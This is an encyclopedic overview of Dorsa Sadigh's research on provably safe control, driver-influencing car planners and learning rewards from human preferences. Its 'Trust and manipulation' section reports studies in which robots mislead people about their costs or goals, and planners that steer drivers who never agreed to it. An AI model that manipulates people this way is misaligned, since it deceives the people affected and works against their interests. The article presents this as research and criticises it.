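# Dorsa Sadigh's research on robots that model, learn from and influence people

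## Provably safe control with a person in the loop, 2011–2017

Dorsa Sadigh is a roboticist at Stanford University who studies how robots can model people, learn from them and influence what they do. Stanford lists her as an associate professor of computer science and of electrical engineering, on partial leave from June 2025 to May 2027. Her group, the Intelligent and Interactive Autonomous Systems Group (ILIAD), builds robots and AI agents that learn from people and act alongside them. She trained at the University of California, Berkeley, where she earned her bachelor's degree in 2012, according to a Stanford biography from 2017, the year she finished her doctorate.

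In most of her work, Sadigh studies what changes when a robot treats a person as an agent with goals rather than as a moving obstacle. A robot that treats people as obstacles predicts where they will go and stays out of the way. In her doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), Sadigh objected that "humans are not simply a disturbance that needs to be avoided". A driver in the next lane has her own aims and reacts to what an autonomous car does, so the car can affect her as well as avoid her. Any proof of safety then rests partly on a claim about human behaviour, which is much harder to establish than a claim about the car's brakes.

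### A lane change in symbols

Suppose an autonomous car has to move into the left lane, where a person is driving slightly behind it. The state x holds the positions, headings and speeds of both cars. At each time step the robot applies a control u_R (steering and acceleration), the person applies a control u_H, and the physics gives the next state:

x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_R, u_H)

A trajectory is a few seconds of such states and actions, and a feature is a measurable property of a trajectory. Sadigh used five features for human drivers: distance to the road's edge, distance to the middle of the lane, speed relative to the limit, heading along the road, and closeness to the other car. A reward function scores how good a trajectory is for someone. Here, it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The robot and the human driver have different reward functions. The robot's includes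 progress towards the left lane, which doesn't matter to the driver behind.

The human model is the robot's mathematical description of how the person chooses her actions. In the dissertation, Sadigh modelled a driver who approximately maximises her own reward. The probability of a sequence of actions is proportional to exp(R), where R is the sequence's total reward, so a sequence with a reward one point higher is about 2.7 times as likely. Sadigh fitted the reward's weights to recordings of a single driver by searching for the weights that made the recordings most probable.

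A specification is a precise statement of what the system must always or eventually do, such as "always stay at least 2 m from the other car" or "eventually reach the left lane". In a reward function that is a weighted sum, good progress can make up for a narrow gap, but a specification that requires a 2 m gap rules out 1.9 m at any speed.

A human in the loop is a person whose actions, choices or corrections are part of how the system works. Examples are the driver of the car behind an autonomous car, and the person in the autonomous car's front seat if she may have to take the wheel.

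### From a requirement to a controller

Sadigh came to these problems from formal methods, the branch of computer science in which researchers state requirements mathematically and prove that a design meets them. The earliest entries in Stanford ILIAD's *Publications* are two 2011 papers she wrote with Sanjit Seshia, later one of her two doctoral advisors, alongside the control theorist Shankar Sastry. One, also with Jonathan Kotker, is on the timing of interrupt-driven programs. The other, also with Orna Kupferman, is on synthesis, the automatic construction of a system from its requirements.

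The requirements were written in temporal logic, which adds time to ordinary true-or-false statements. In Linear Temporal Logic, G p means that p holds at every future moment, F p that it holds at some future moment, and X p that it holds at the next one. G(p → F q) requires that whenever p holds, q eventually holds. Synthesis turns such a formula into a game between the system and its environment, which includes everyone else on the road. A strategy that satisfies the formula whatever the environment does is a controller that is correct by construction. If no such strategy exists, the environment has a counterstrategy, a plan of moves that forces a violation.

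When traffic is treated as the opponent, there is often a counterstrategy, because other drivers could in principle do something dangerous at any moment. In *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems* (2014), Li, Sadigh and colleagues proposed using the counterstrategy to work out when a car should call its driver. Their system consists of an automatic controller, the human operator, and an advisory controller that requests the handover. They set four criteria for it. The system must base its requests on what it has already observed, not forecasts (monitoring), and call the driver as little as possible (minimally intervening). It must also call early enough for the driver to respond (prescient) and keep to the specification until the driver takes over (conditionally correct).

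The algorithm represents the counterstrategy as a graph in which nodes are traffic situations and arrows are moves by the environment. It first marks the situations that are already lost, because the car has no legal next move or because play can cycle forever without reaching some goal. It then removes every situation fewer than T steps away from those, where T is the driver's response time. In the remaining graph, it looks for the set of arrows with the lowest total weight whose removal cuts the starting situations off from failure. An arrow has more weight the further it lies from failure, since an early handover leaves the driver steering for longer, and less when the environment has many other possible moves, since the dangerous one is then less likely. Each arrow in the cut becomes an assumption that the environment will not make that move in that situation. The automatic controller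 is provably correct as long as the assumptions hold, and a monitor alerts the driver to take over as soon as one fails.

Li and colleagues tried this on a small car-following problem. Car A must keep car B in view on a road of ten numbered squares, but car C can pull in between them and block A's sensors, so no fully automatic controller can guarantee success. With T = 1, the algorithm returned three assumptions, all about the starting position, with A on square 4, B on 6 and C on 1. In each of the three moves they forbid, C advances to square 3 or 5. Car A therefore alerts its driver when C starts to come up alongside, one step before A could lose sight of B.

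The method's only assumption about the driver is T, the reaction time measured in steps. Li and colleagues cite reaction times between 1 and 2.5 seconds, depending on the driver and the task. If each step lasted half a second, T would be between 2 and 5. The range comes from a 1982 work on drivers' reactions to road stimuli, and someone who has stopped steering altogether may well be slower. The theorem guarantees a warning at least T steps before an unsafe state, and correct automatic driving for T − 1 steps after the warning. It does not guarantee that the driver then avoids the danger, because the operator in the model may respond to the road in any way. Li and colleagues preferred handing control to the person over letting the machine override the person, because they thought nobody could model the environment well enough to make overriding safe. They left the return of control to the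 car as an idea for later work.

### Continuous motion and impossible requirements

A model made of ten squares represents a road poorly. Signal Temporal Logic, which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic had introduced for monitoring, applies temporal logic's operators to real-valued signals over intervals of real time. In 2015, with Vasumathi Raman, Alexandre Donzé, Richard Murray and Seshia, Sadigh showed how to synthesise controllers from Signal Temporal Logic formulas for an adversarial environment. The method translates the formula into constraints on an optimisation problem. The controller then plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step and plans again.

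When the constraints contradict each other, the optimiser finds no plan. A 2016 paper led by Shromona Ghosh, which became a chapter of the dissertation, presents a method that identifies the conflicting clauses of the specification and proposes the smallest repair. In one simulated lane change, the plan failed after 1.2 seconds, and the repair raised the acceleration limit from 1 to 3.5 and the speed limit from 1 to 1.54, in the simulator's units. In a left turn across traffic, where the researchers had ruled out changes to the traffic-light rules, the proposed acceleration limit was 11.903. That repair is mathematically valid but probably useless for a real car. An engineer still has to specify which requirements describe physical limits and which are preferences.

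### Requirements that hold with a given probability

Both logics assume that the car knows where everything is. Real sensors give estimates. Sadigh and Kapoor (2015), in *Safe Control under Uncertainty*, which appeared at a robotics conference in 2016, therefore put probability inside the requirement. In their Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic a basic condition has the form

P(λ_α(ξ(t)) < 0) > 1 − ε

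where ξ(t) is the state and control at time t, λ is a function that is negative when the situation is safe, α is an uncertain quantity such as another car's speed, and ε is the tolerated chance of error. The distribution of α comes from a learned model, and new sensor data update it as the robot moves.

An illustrative case shows the effect. Let the required gap be 2 m and the confidence 95%, so that ε = 0.05, and let the error in the measured gap follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σ. The 95% point of the standard Gaussian lies 1.645 standard deviations above its mean, so the mean gap m must satisfy

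m ≥ 2 + 1.645σ

The car must aim for a greater distance when uncertainty is higher, about 2.82 m with σ = 0.5 m and about 3.65 m with σ = 1 m. Sadigh and Kapoor derived the general version for conditions that are linear in a Gaussian α, and showed that each such condition is a convex constraint, which optimisers handle efficiently.

In their driving test, a car turns right at a red light while another car approaches. When the planner treated the other car's speed as exactly known, the turning car went first. With a standard deviation of 0.4 on that speed and ε = 0.2, it waited and turned afterwards, although nobody had written a rule for waiting. But ε = 0.2 requires only 80% confidence, which is low for avoiding a collision (in the example above, it would cut the required mean gap at σ = 0.5 m to 2.42 m), and the condition applies to each time step separately. If twenty steps each held with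 probability 0.95, independently, all twenty would hold only about 36% of the time. Real errors are correlated, and most steps leave more room than the minimum, so the true probability should be higher, but the formula does not give it. Planning was also slow, with each round taking up to two seconds on an ordinary processor for time steps of 0.1 second.

Their other test involved a small flying robot that had to learn the height of the ceiling above it. Its plans had to meet a 95% confidence requirement. The robot's first estimate was too high, and its first plan went through the real ceiling. New readings corrected the estimate in time, and the robot arrived safely. The first plan had still met the requirement, because confidence was measured under the robot's current beliefs, which were wrong.

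### What a guarantee depends on

The guarantees from all of these methods are only as good as their models of the world and the people in it. A typical specification for synthesis has the form "if the environment behaves as assumed, the system does as required". If the assumption fails, this formula counts as satisfied whatever the car then does.

A verifier needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to check. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) explains why people make the environment hard to model. If the model allows any human behavior, the verifier reports many failures that would never occur. If the model is learned from data, it inherits the gaps in the data and in the features a designer thought of. They proposed that the system identify the assumptions under which its guarantee holds, choose assumptions it can check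 while running, and, where there is an operator, explain in understandable terms why it may be unable to meet the requirement. For autonomous driving, they thought full correctness by construction "difficult, if not impossible", and recommended combining proofs at design time with monitoring on the road and a simpler, verified backup controller.

This position is sensible, but it shifts much of the difficulty to monitoring. A monitor can detect that a car has crossed a line, but detecting that a driver has stopped paying attention is harder. The evidence that useful assumptions can be extracted automatically also covered only cases described in the paper as simple.

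Sadigh and fourteen co-authors wrote *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* (Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues, 2020), a survey that grew out of a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany and appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in 2021. The survey called it unrealistic to verify a complete human-robot system. It argued that much of the value of a formal model is that designers have to write down their assumptions, which shows where a guarantee stops and helps the system fail gracefully when an assumption breaks. It also raised two difficulties that the earlier work had barely touched. The first is that operators grow less cautious as a machine becomes familiar, so an assumption about their behavior that was true at first may become false. The second is that people vary much more than robots of the same type, so there is no "typical" human to model.

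They also questioned what "safe" should mean. The safest way to merge onto a motorway is to wait until no car is near, which on a busy road means waiting indefinitely. A rehabilitation robot has to keep a patient upright without doing the exercise for her. A rule against collisions covers neither the need to merge nor the right amount of help, and Kress-Gazit and colleagues found very few formal specifications of good interaction in the literature. The question remains open. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), a survey, lists methods that model the person as an adversary, a collaborator or an uncertain agent, and others that leave the person out of the model and rely on their feedback. It still describes human-robot interaction as an area where formal synthesis could have a strong impact.

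### The agenda of the dissertation

Sadigh divided her dissertation into two parts. "Safe control" covers the work described so far: handover, synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic, the probabilistic version, and diagnosis and repair. "Interaction-aware control" comes first in the text, although most of its papers came later. It models the robot's influence on the person, and includes a driving planner, a test of how wrong the planner's model of the person can be before a collision becomes possible, and a way to learn reward functions by asking people to compare trajectories.

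The two parts are less connected than the title suggests. The handover controller represents the driver by a reaction time, while the planner represents her by a reward function, and no theorem covers a car that both influences a driver and is guaranteed to satisfy a temporal-logic specification. The final chapter lists nine remaining challenges, several of them carried over from the paper with Seshia and Sastry: modelling the environment, writing specifications (it is unclear, for example, how to specify a module that recognises pedestrians), modelling systems that keep learning, generating training data, and making verification and optimisation scale. Another is actively generating test scenarios. Developers measured reliability in miles driven, but Sadigh argued that the quality of those miles matters more than their number, so formal tools should search for the rare situations that end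 in accidents.

The remaining three concern people. The first is traffic that mixes human and autonomous cars, where a central authority could route some vehicles while the rest choose for themselves. There was no theory for this mixture. The second is that individuals differ from any one fitted model, and a controller needs to withstand the differences. The third is bounded rationality, the limits on how well people reason and choose. Sadigh's human model assumes approximately rational drivers, but she noted that no rational reward function explains what people do in extreme events such as car accidents. Safety guarantees matter most in such events. She suggested using behavioural economics to build better models, which might also help estimate the probability of losses, and so help design insurance for semi-autonomous cars.

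## Modelling and influencing drivers and partners, 2016–2022

When human drivers merge into a busy lane, they edge over, and the car behind usually slows down. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016), Sadigh, Sastry, Seshia and the Berkeley roboticist Anca Dragan built a planner that predicts this reaction and uses it.

### Planning through the driver's response

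The car starts with a reward function for the driver, R_H, learned from recordings of one person driving in a simulator. It then takes a candidate plan u_R for the next few moments and works out the driver's best response:

u_H*(x, u_R) = argmax R_H(x, u_R, u_H), over all u_H

Here "argmax" picks out the actions with the highest reward. The car chooses the plan that turns out best for itself once the driver has responded:

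u_R* = argmax R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R)), over all u_R

The car carries out the first step of its plan, observes the road again and replans. Avoiding a collision is only one term in the car's reward function, R_R, so the plan isn't guaranteed to avoid one.

The car cannot try every plan, so it improves one plan by small changes. To do that, it needs to know how a small change in its own plan would alter the driver's response. At the driver's best response, the slope of R_H with respect to her own actions is zero, and it has to remain zero as the car's plan changes. Differentiating that condition gives

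∂u_H*/∂u_R = −[∂²R_H/∂u_H²]⁻¹ · ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R

The first factor is small when the driver would lose a lot by departing from her current course, in which case she barely reacts. The second measures how strongly the car's actions change what is best for her. With this formula the planner ran in close to real time, though it found only a locally best plan.

A merge is a game between two players, each of whom can influence the other without knowing exactly what the other wants. In her dissertation, Sadigh gave several reasons for not solving that game. The computation is prohibitive even when each player has only a few moves, and no known method handled continuous steering and acceleration. A game can also have several equilibria (pairs of strategies where neither player gains by changing only their own), with no clear way to choose among them. Finally, people don't seem to solve games when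 they drive.

The simplified version makes the car the leader and the driver the follower. It assumes the driver responds as if she knew the car's plan, which Sadigh justified by the short planning horizon. Sadigh did not expect the model to work in adversarial situations. A driver who has decided never to let anyone in, for example, commits before the car does, which the model doesn't allow for.

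Sadigh tested the planner on ten people with at least two years' driving experience, who used a steering wheel and pedals in a simple simulator. In the control condition, the car's reward covered ordinary driving, such as avoiding collisions and keeping up speed. In the experimental condition, an extra term rewarded the car for slowing the driver down, moving her to the left or right, or getting her to cross an intersection first. The car's unscripted manoeuvres came from the optimisation, and included pulling in ahead of the driver, blocking two lanes so that she moved to the third, and backing up slightly at the intersection to let her go.

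All three effects appeared. Drivers' squared speed was lower when the car was rewarded for slowing them (F(1, 160) = 228.54), their sideways position shifted in the intended direction (F(2, 227) = 55.58), and more of them crossed first (χ²(1, 129) = 106.41), with p < 0.0001 for each test. The drivers did not behave exactly like the simulated ideal driver. The results are good evidence that the car can influence people in a simulator, where they can't be hurt in a crash. But the study measured the same effects that the car was rewarded for producing, so it doesn't show whether the roads would be safer.

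### Probing a driver's style

Suppose waiting is worth 1 to the car, and edging in is worth 4 if the driver brakes and −10 if she does not. If she fails to brake with probability p, edging in is worth 4(1 − p) − 10p = 4 − 14p on average. That is better than waiting only if p is below 3/14, or about 21%. A planner that accounts for only the most likely response would edge in even at p = 40%.

Now suppose half of all drivers are attentive and fail to brake 5% of the time, while the other half are distracted and fail 60% of the time. The overall chance of failure is 32.5%, so the car should wait. If it knew which kind of driver it faced, it would edge in ahead of the attentive ones (a payoff of 3.3) and wait for the distracted ones (a payoff of 1), for an average of 2.15. Finding out can therefore raise the expected payoff by up to 1.15. Drifting slightly towards the lane to find out is reversible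 and may reduce the payoff by much less than that.

Later in 2016 the same four researchers published a planner that does this. The car keeps a belief b(θ), the probability that the driver is of type θ, and updates it after each of her actions:

b_new(θ) ∝ b(θ) · P(u_H | x, u_R, θ)

The car's reward then becomes r_R + λ[H(b) − H(b_new)]. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when b puts all the probability on one driver type. λ, which the researchers chose by experiment, sets how much weight reducing that uncertainty gets relative to r_R. They used two types, attentive and distracted, and made the distracted one by manually reducing the weight on avoiding collisions.

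Sadigh ran the second study with eight licensed drivers aged 21 to 26. Each drove both attentively and while playing a game on a phone, against a car that probed and a car that only observed. The probing car nudged into the driver's lane, braked in front of the driver or inched into an intersection. Averaged over both cars, the estimated probability that a driver was attentive was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. The probing car's estimates were significantly better than the observing car's, whether drivers were attentive or distracted (p < 0.0001).

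These tests were easier than real driving because the car only had to distinguish two states that the experimenters had assigned. Probing is also risky because the drivers it is meant to detect are the least likely to react in time. The car retreated when drivers seemed distracted, and at the intersection it backed up. But Sadigh reported that the car's basic reward function was sometimes inadequate, and that the car sometimes came dangerously close to the other vehicle or hit it. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) combined the two planners in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* and extended the probing to drivers' intentions. For example, a car can slow down and make room to see whether the driver beside it wants to merge.

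### When people are not optimal planners

Both planners assume that drivers choose near-rationally and that one fitted model suits everyone, assumptions that Sadigh's dissertation had identified as weak. In *Verifying Robustness of Human-Aware Autonomous Cars*, Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia (2019) examined how wrong the model can be before a collision becomes possible. They assumed that the driver's true reward differs from the learned one by less than δ on every trajectory, then searched for the actions that were worst for the car among all those that such a driver might choose.

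Checking every possible reward function sounds hopeless, but they proved that a single condition is enough. The driver's actions must satisfy

R_H(x, u_R*, u_H) > R_H* − 2δ

where R_H* is the learned reward of the response that the car expects. The 2 is there because the model may overrate the expected response by up to δ and underrate the dangerous one by up to δ. The search took a quarter of a second on average.

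In simulation, a collision became possible at δ = 0.11 for a lane change and at δ = 0.025 for an intersection. Sadigh and colleagues settled on a realistic δ of 0.1 after asking a person to compare 100 pairs of trajectories, so the lane change passed narrowly and the intersection failed by a factor of four. They gave this bound a "confidence level" of 0.74, but they had defined the same symbol as the tolerated error, which would make the confidence only 26%. Even 74% is far too low for a car. The search also seemed to get stuck at local optima in the intersection case, so it may miss collisions, which makes it better at finding failures than at proving safety.

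The other reply is to build a better model of how people choose. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, started from a familiar finding: many people prefer a certain $100 to an 80% chance of $130, although the gamble is worth $104 on average. The usual "noisily rational" model always makes the option with the higher expected reward the more likely choice, so it cannot predict this. They replaced it with cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics that distorts both rewards and probabilities. A loss of size L counts as −λL^β, where λ above 1 makes losses loom larger than gains, and a probability p counts as

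w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.6, for instance, a 5% chance counts as about 13%.

Thirty people recruited online imagined approaching a yellow light in a rental car that was due back. Stopping meant a late fee, and running a red light meant a $500 ticket. Most chose to stop even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red, which made accelerating the better bet. The risk-aware model fitted these choices much better than the noisily rational one. When the chance was 95% and stopping was best, the two models fitted the choices equally well.

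Kwon and colleagues then had a robot arm stack cups with a partner. A stable tower earned 20 points, and an unstable one earned 105 but collapsed 80% of the time, so its expected value was 21. In the laboratory, ten participants built the stable tower in 75% of trials. The standard model predicted that they would choose the unstable tower, whose expected value was only one point higher, so a robot using it kept reaching for the cups they wanted. Participants finished faster with the risk-aware robot, and its arm travelled a shorter distance, which the researchers used as a measure of safety. However, the new model has more parameters to fit, and the robot needs to know the odds and rewards that the person faces. The studies with people also covered only single decisions, whereas a merge involves a series of them.

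### Partners who change between encounters

People also learn from what a robot does. If an autonomous car brakes for no apparent reason, the driver behind may slow down the first time and overtake it the next. Modelling this as a game requires tracking what each side has learned about the other, including what each thinks the other has learned. The amount of computation grows with every encounter. Stanford ILIAD's *Learning and Influencing Interactions* gives this growth as the reason the group turned to compact, learned descriptions of a partner.

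*Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) presents a method called LILI, for Learning and Influencing Latent Intent. LILI represents the partner by a latent strategy z, a short list of numbers that the robot infers but never observes directly. The strategy stays fixed during one encounter and may change before the next. One neural network, the encoder, predicts the next z from the record of the last encounter. A second network, the decoder, uses that z to predict what the robot will experience in that encounter. The decoder's errors train both networks, so no one has to label the partner's strategies. A third network chooses the robot's actions given z.

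The robot learns to influence its partner because LILI maximises reward over many encounters. It may accept a worse result now if that leads the partner to a more convenient strategy later. The researchers added no separate reward for influence.

They tested LILI at air hockey with two robot arms. The striker always aimed away from the spot where the blocker had last blocked a shot, and the blocker got a bonus for blocks on the left. A blocker moving at random stopped 18% of shots. One trained by standard reinforcement learning, without a latent strategy, stopped 44%, and LILI stopped 91%. LILI also drew 41% of shots to the left, while a version trained to consider only the current encounter faced shots spread evenly over left, middle and right.

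There is much less evidence from play against people. One expert player, following the same rule as the robot striker, took 40 shots against each of two blockers. The standard blocker stopped 18 and the version of LILI without influence stopped 29. Xie and colleagues found the full version too brittle for human opponents, because it had learned to block with the edges of its paddle and failed when people shot imperfectly. They had planned a study with at least ten people, but pandemic restrictions cut short their time in the laboratory. The 91% result therefore comes from play against a predictable robot, and the experiment with the expert did not test LILI's influence on a person.

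Partners who meet often also settle on conventions, which are shared ways of coordinating, such as who leads and who follows when two people carry a table. A robot that has learned a convention does not need to work out its partner's whole plan each time. In 2021 Andy Shih, Arjun Sawhney, Jovana Kondic, Stefano Ermon and Sadigh proposed a modular method that, according to Stanford ILIAD, learns conventions separately from how they evolve. Another method from that year, SILI, steers the partner towards a stable strategy, which makes learning easier for the robot.

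The group used the same kind of compression to help people control assistive arms. To eat with a wheelchair-mounted arm, a person has to guide the position and angle of a fork through every movement, and some users have said they don't bother. With ILIAD's systems, the person decides what to do and the robot follows, using a learned mapping from simple joystick movements to useful motions of the whole arm. A later version also accepts spoken or written language.

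### Trust and manipulation

Xie and colleagues illustrated LILI with a car that builds a speeding driver's trust so that she will follow it, then gradually slows her down near roadworks. The purpose is benign, but the method would work as well for a purpose she would reject. Losey and Sadigh (2019) examined that possibility in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*.

In their example, a person and a robot set a table in two rounds. Only one of them can carry plates in each round, up to two at a time. Each gets 1 point for every plate on the table. Carrying u plates in a round costs the robot 0.2u² and the person 0.25u². If the person knows the robot's costs, the robot carries two plates in each round and scores 2.4, while the person scores 4.

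Suppose instead that the person doesn't know how hard carrying is for the robot and trusts its actions to show her. The robot brings one plate and stops. She concludes that carrying is hard for it and brings two herself. The table has three plates instead of four, the robot's score rises by 0.4 to 2.8, and hers falls by 2 to 2. This would not fool a suspicious person with good reason to think that carrying is easy for the robot, and the robot would carry all four plates.

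The robot misled the person because that was the best plan under its reward and its model of her, not because anyone had programmed it to deceive. Losey and Sadigh themselves used the word "manipulating". They argued that such behaviour can be useful in rehabilitation, where a robot that helps too much leaves the patient with too little to do. Influence can also benefit both sides. In a simulated table-pushing task, a robot that first pulled the wrong way got the person to take over sooner, and both scored better on the task.

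Losey and Sadigh tested the idea on ten volunteers who balanced a simulated pendulum with a robot's help. One version of the robot always helped, while the other first knocked the pendulum off balance to get the person involved. Participants did more of the work with the second version, but the pendulum stayed upright for less of the time. They were also less convinced that this robot's goal was to keep the pendulum upright, with an average rating of 3.45 out of 7 against 5.60 for the first version, yet felt they understood the two robots about equally well. Losey and Sadigh concluded that the second robot had misled them. The participants were partly right, though, because that robot did have a second goal, which was to keep them involved.

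The rehabilitation argument is strongest when the patient has agreed to a therapy that makes her work. She may not need to know which movement is a prompt, but she knows what the robot is for. A driver on a public road has not agreed to be influenced, and the car's reward may favour its passenger's interests over hers. None of these planners includes a term for whether the person would accept the influence if she understood it. A designer could add the person's reward to the robot's, which would remove the incentive in the plate example, but only if the robot's estimate of her reward were correct.

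Sadigh has presented influence mainly as a benefit. In *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, her 2020 article for the National Academy of Engineering, she described the cars' actions as "more assertive, more efficient, and in many settings safer". She also extended the idea to whole road networks, where autonomous cars could take longer routes to relieve congestion and pricing could encourage their passengers to accept the delay. In traffic simulations, average delay was four times as high in the worst outcome with selfish routing as in the best outcome with altruistic autonomous cars. Pricing is a form of influence that passengers can see and refuse. Sadigh's stated long-term aim was a theory for designing automation's effects on human decisions, leading to safe and transparent systems. The plate-carrying robot's strategy would not be transparent, because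 it works only while the person misunderstands the robot's objective.

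## Learning what people want from comparisons and other feedback, 2017–2025

The driving planners used a reward function to predict what a person would do. In 2017 Sadigh began learning reward functions to find out what a person wants a robot to do. Recordings of the person's own behaviour are a poor guide to that. A driver may want a car to drive more cautiously than she does. Someone using an assistive arm usually can't demonstrate the movement she wants, because she would have to coordinate seven joints at once. Scores are also hard to give, since few people could say whether a manoeuvre's safety deserves a 6 or a 7 out of 10.

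Most people can say which of two manoeuvres they prefer. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) therefore proposed learning from preference queries, in which a person sees two or more trajectories and chooses the better one. Their algorithm generates each query from scratch, including the surrounding traffic, so researchers can ask about situations that are rare in recorded driving, such as a choice between two bad outcomes.

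### From an answer to a reward function

The reward is again a weighted sum of features:

R(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ)

Here ξ is a trajectory, Φ(ξ) is the list of its features added up over time, and w is the list of weights to be learned. At the start, every w of length 1 or less is equally likely. The two trajectories in a query, ξ_A and ξ_B, begin in the same state, and the other car makes the same moves in both. Their feature difference is φ = Φ(ξ_A) − Φ(ξ_B). If the person prefers A, the answer I is +1, and if she prefers B, it is −1. The algorithm then multiplies the probability of each w by

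f(w) = min(1, exp(I w·φ))

Weights consistent with the answer keep their full probability. The more strongly other weights favour the rejected trajectory, the more probability they lose, but they never lose all of it, so a single careless answer can't rule out the right weights.

Suppose there are two features, progress and distance from other cars, and three equally likely sets of weights: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). Trajectory A scores one point higher than B on progress and one point lower on distance, so φ = (1, −1). The person picks A. The values of w·φ are 1, −1 and −1.4, which give factors of 1, 0.37 and 0.25. Rescaling these to sum to one gives probabilities of about 0.62, 0.23 and 0.15. The first set, which gives weight only to progress, is now the most likely.

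The algorithm has to choose a query before it has the answer. It scores each possible query by the "volume" that an answer would remove, meaning the total probability lost before rescaling. In the example, answer A removes 46% of the volume and answer B would have removed 21%. The score is the smaller of the two, and the algorithm looks for the query with the highest score:

max over φ of min{E[1 − f_φ(w)], E[1 − f_−φ(w)]}

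The two terms are the expected losses after answers A and B. The algorithm estimates them by averaging over weights sampled from the current distribution. It then adjusts the cars' starting positions and controls to raise the score, considering only trajectories the cars could physically drive.

In her dissertation, Sadigh tested the method on a simulated user who answered according to hidden weights for five driving features. The method's estimates were significantly closer to those weights than the estimates from a version that did not select queries by the volume they would remove and a version that picked queries from a fixed sample (p < 0.0001 for both). After 200 queries, the distribution over possible weights had settled near the true ones. The method lost its advantage over the fixed-sample version in a test where the algorithms could choose any feature difference without having to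 find trajectories that produce it.

Two hundred questions are too many for most people, so in the usability study each participant answered ten, which adjusted a reference distribution. Participants rated the driving produced by their learned weights higher than driving produced by slightly altered or very different weights. However, most of them ended up with very similar weights, so the study didn't show that people can use the method to personalise a car. Sadigh attributed this similarity to the limited features and the simulator. The shared starting point and the small number of answers may also have kept the weights close together.

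### When the best question teaches nothing

The update rule above is a convenient approximation. The underlying model of how people answer is a softmax, in which each option's probability is proportional to exp(R). Sadigh had used the same model for drivers.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that under this model two identical trajectories maximise the volume removed. Whatever the weights are, each answer then has probability 1/2, so either answer removes half the volume, and no query can score higher. But it halves the probability of every w alike, and after rescaling nothing has changed. In the example with three sets of weights, the softmax model gives the query about progress and distance a score of 0.40, while a pair of identical trajectories scores 0.50. (The approximate rule escapes this particular trap, because with φ = 0 it removes nothing.)

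The flaw also weakens the 2017 method's guarantee. Sadigh had proved that choosing the best query one at a time removes at least a fraction 1 − ε of the volume that the best possible strategy removes, given ln(1/ε) times as many queries. Guaranteeing 95% as much volume takes about three times as many queries. But the proof assumes the softmax model, under which an algorithm can remove volume without learning anything. Bıyık and colleagues concluded that the method had worked in practice because the optimiser tended to stop at other queries that were only locally best, which could be more informative.

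Queries with slightly different options can be nearly as bad. If a robot wants to know how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 m/s is equally likely, the volume criterion leads it to offer 4.9 or 5.1 m/s. Few people could tell these apart. The repair was to maximise information gain instead:

H(q | Q) − E_w[H(q | w, Q)]

Q is the query, q is the person's answer, and H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty that the probing car also used. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is how unsure the person would be, averaged over the possible weights. A query scores well if the robot can't predict the answer but the person finds it easy to give. For identical trajectories, both terms equal one bit, so the gain is zero. For the query about progress and distance, the gain is about 0.97 − 0.80 = 0.17 bits.

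Bıyık and colleagues also derived a rule for when the robot should stop asking questions. Each question has a penalty, based for example on the time it takes to answer, and the robot should stop once every remaining question has a penalty greater than the information it is expected to provide.

They compared the two criteria with 15 people in two simulations, one of driving and one of a robot tossing an object into baskets, and with 12 people on a Fetch robot, which has an arm on a mobile base. Each participant answered 15 questions from each method in random order. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings (p < 0.005). In the two simulations, they also saw significantly fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart with information gain, and preferred the behaviour learned from it (p < 0.05). The researchers did not test which learned behaviour people preferred on the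 Fetch robot because computing its best trajectories took too long. Participants had ranked the features in plain language beforehand to help them answer consistently, so people without that preparation may give noisier answers. The method also depends on the softmax model to predict which questions are easy.

Computing a good query takes time, and the person has to wait for it. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), Bıyık and Sadigh generated several queries at once, which shortens the wait while keeping the number of answers low. Another problem is that a weighted sum of features can't represent every preference. If speed is a feature, for example, the reward can favour driving faster or slower but can't peak at a comfortable speed in between. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020), Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues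 replaced the sum with a Gaussian process, which doesn't fix the shape of the reward in advance. An answer to a two-way comparison also carries at most one bit of information, while a demonstration carries much more but is often poor. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019), Palan, Landolfi and colleagues used demonstrations to get a rough distribution over the weights, then refined it with comparisons.

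### Teachers who contradict each other

For tasks that need many small movements, Sadigh's group also used imitation learning, which trains a robot to copy recorded human demonstrations. Several teachers can supply more demonstrations than one, but they may do the same task in different ways. One person picks up a nut by moving across the table and then down, while another moves down first. Both ways work, but a robot trained on a mixture may switch between them partway and fail.

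Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, measured how adding a second person's demonstrations affected a simulated robot learning to place a round nut on a peg. Trained on 30 demonstrations from one skilled operator, the robot succeeded 13.3% of the time. Adding ten demonstrations from the least compatible of the other operators lowered success to 7.3%. Adding ten from either of two other operators raised it, to 22.0% and 17.3% respectively, while ten more from the original operator raised it to 26.7%.

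To find the conflicts, the researchers trained five neural networks on the original demonstrations. Where the five disagree about what to do, the situation is new to the robot, and any demonstration counts as compatible. Where they agree, the score is

1 − min((a_predicted − a_shown)² / λ, 1)

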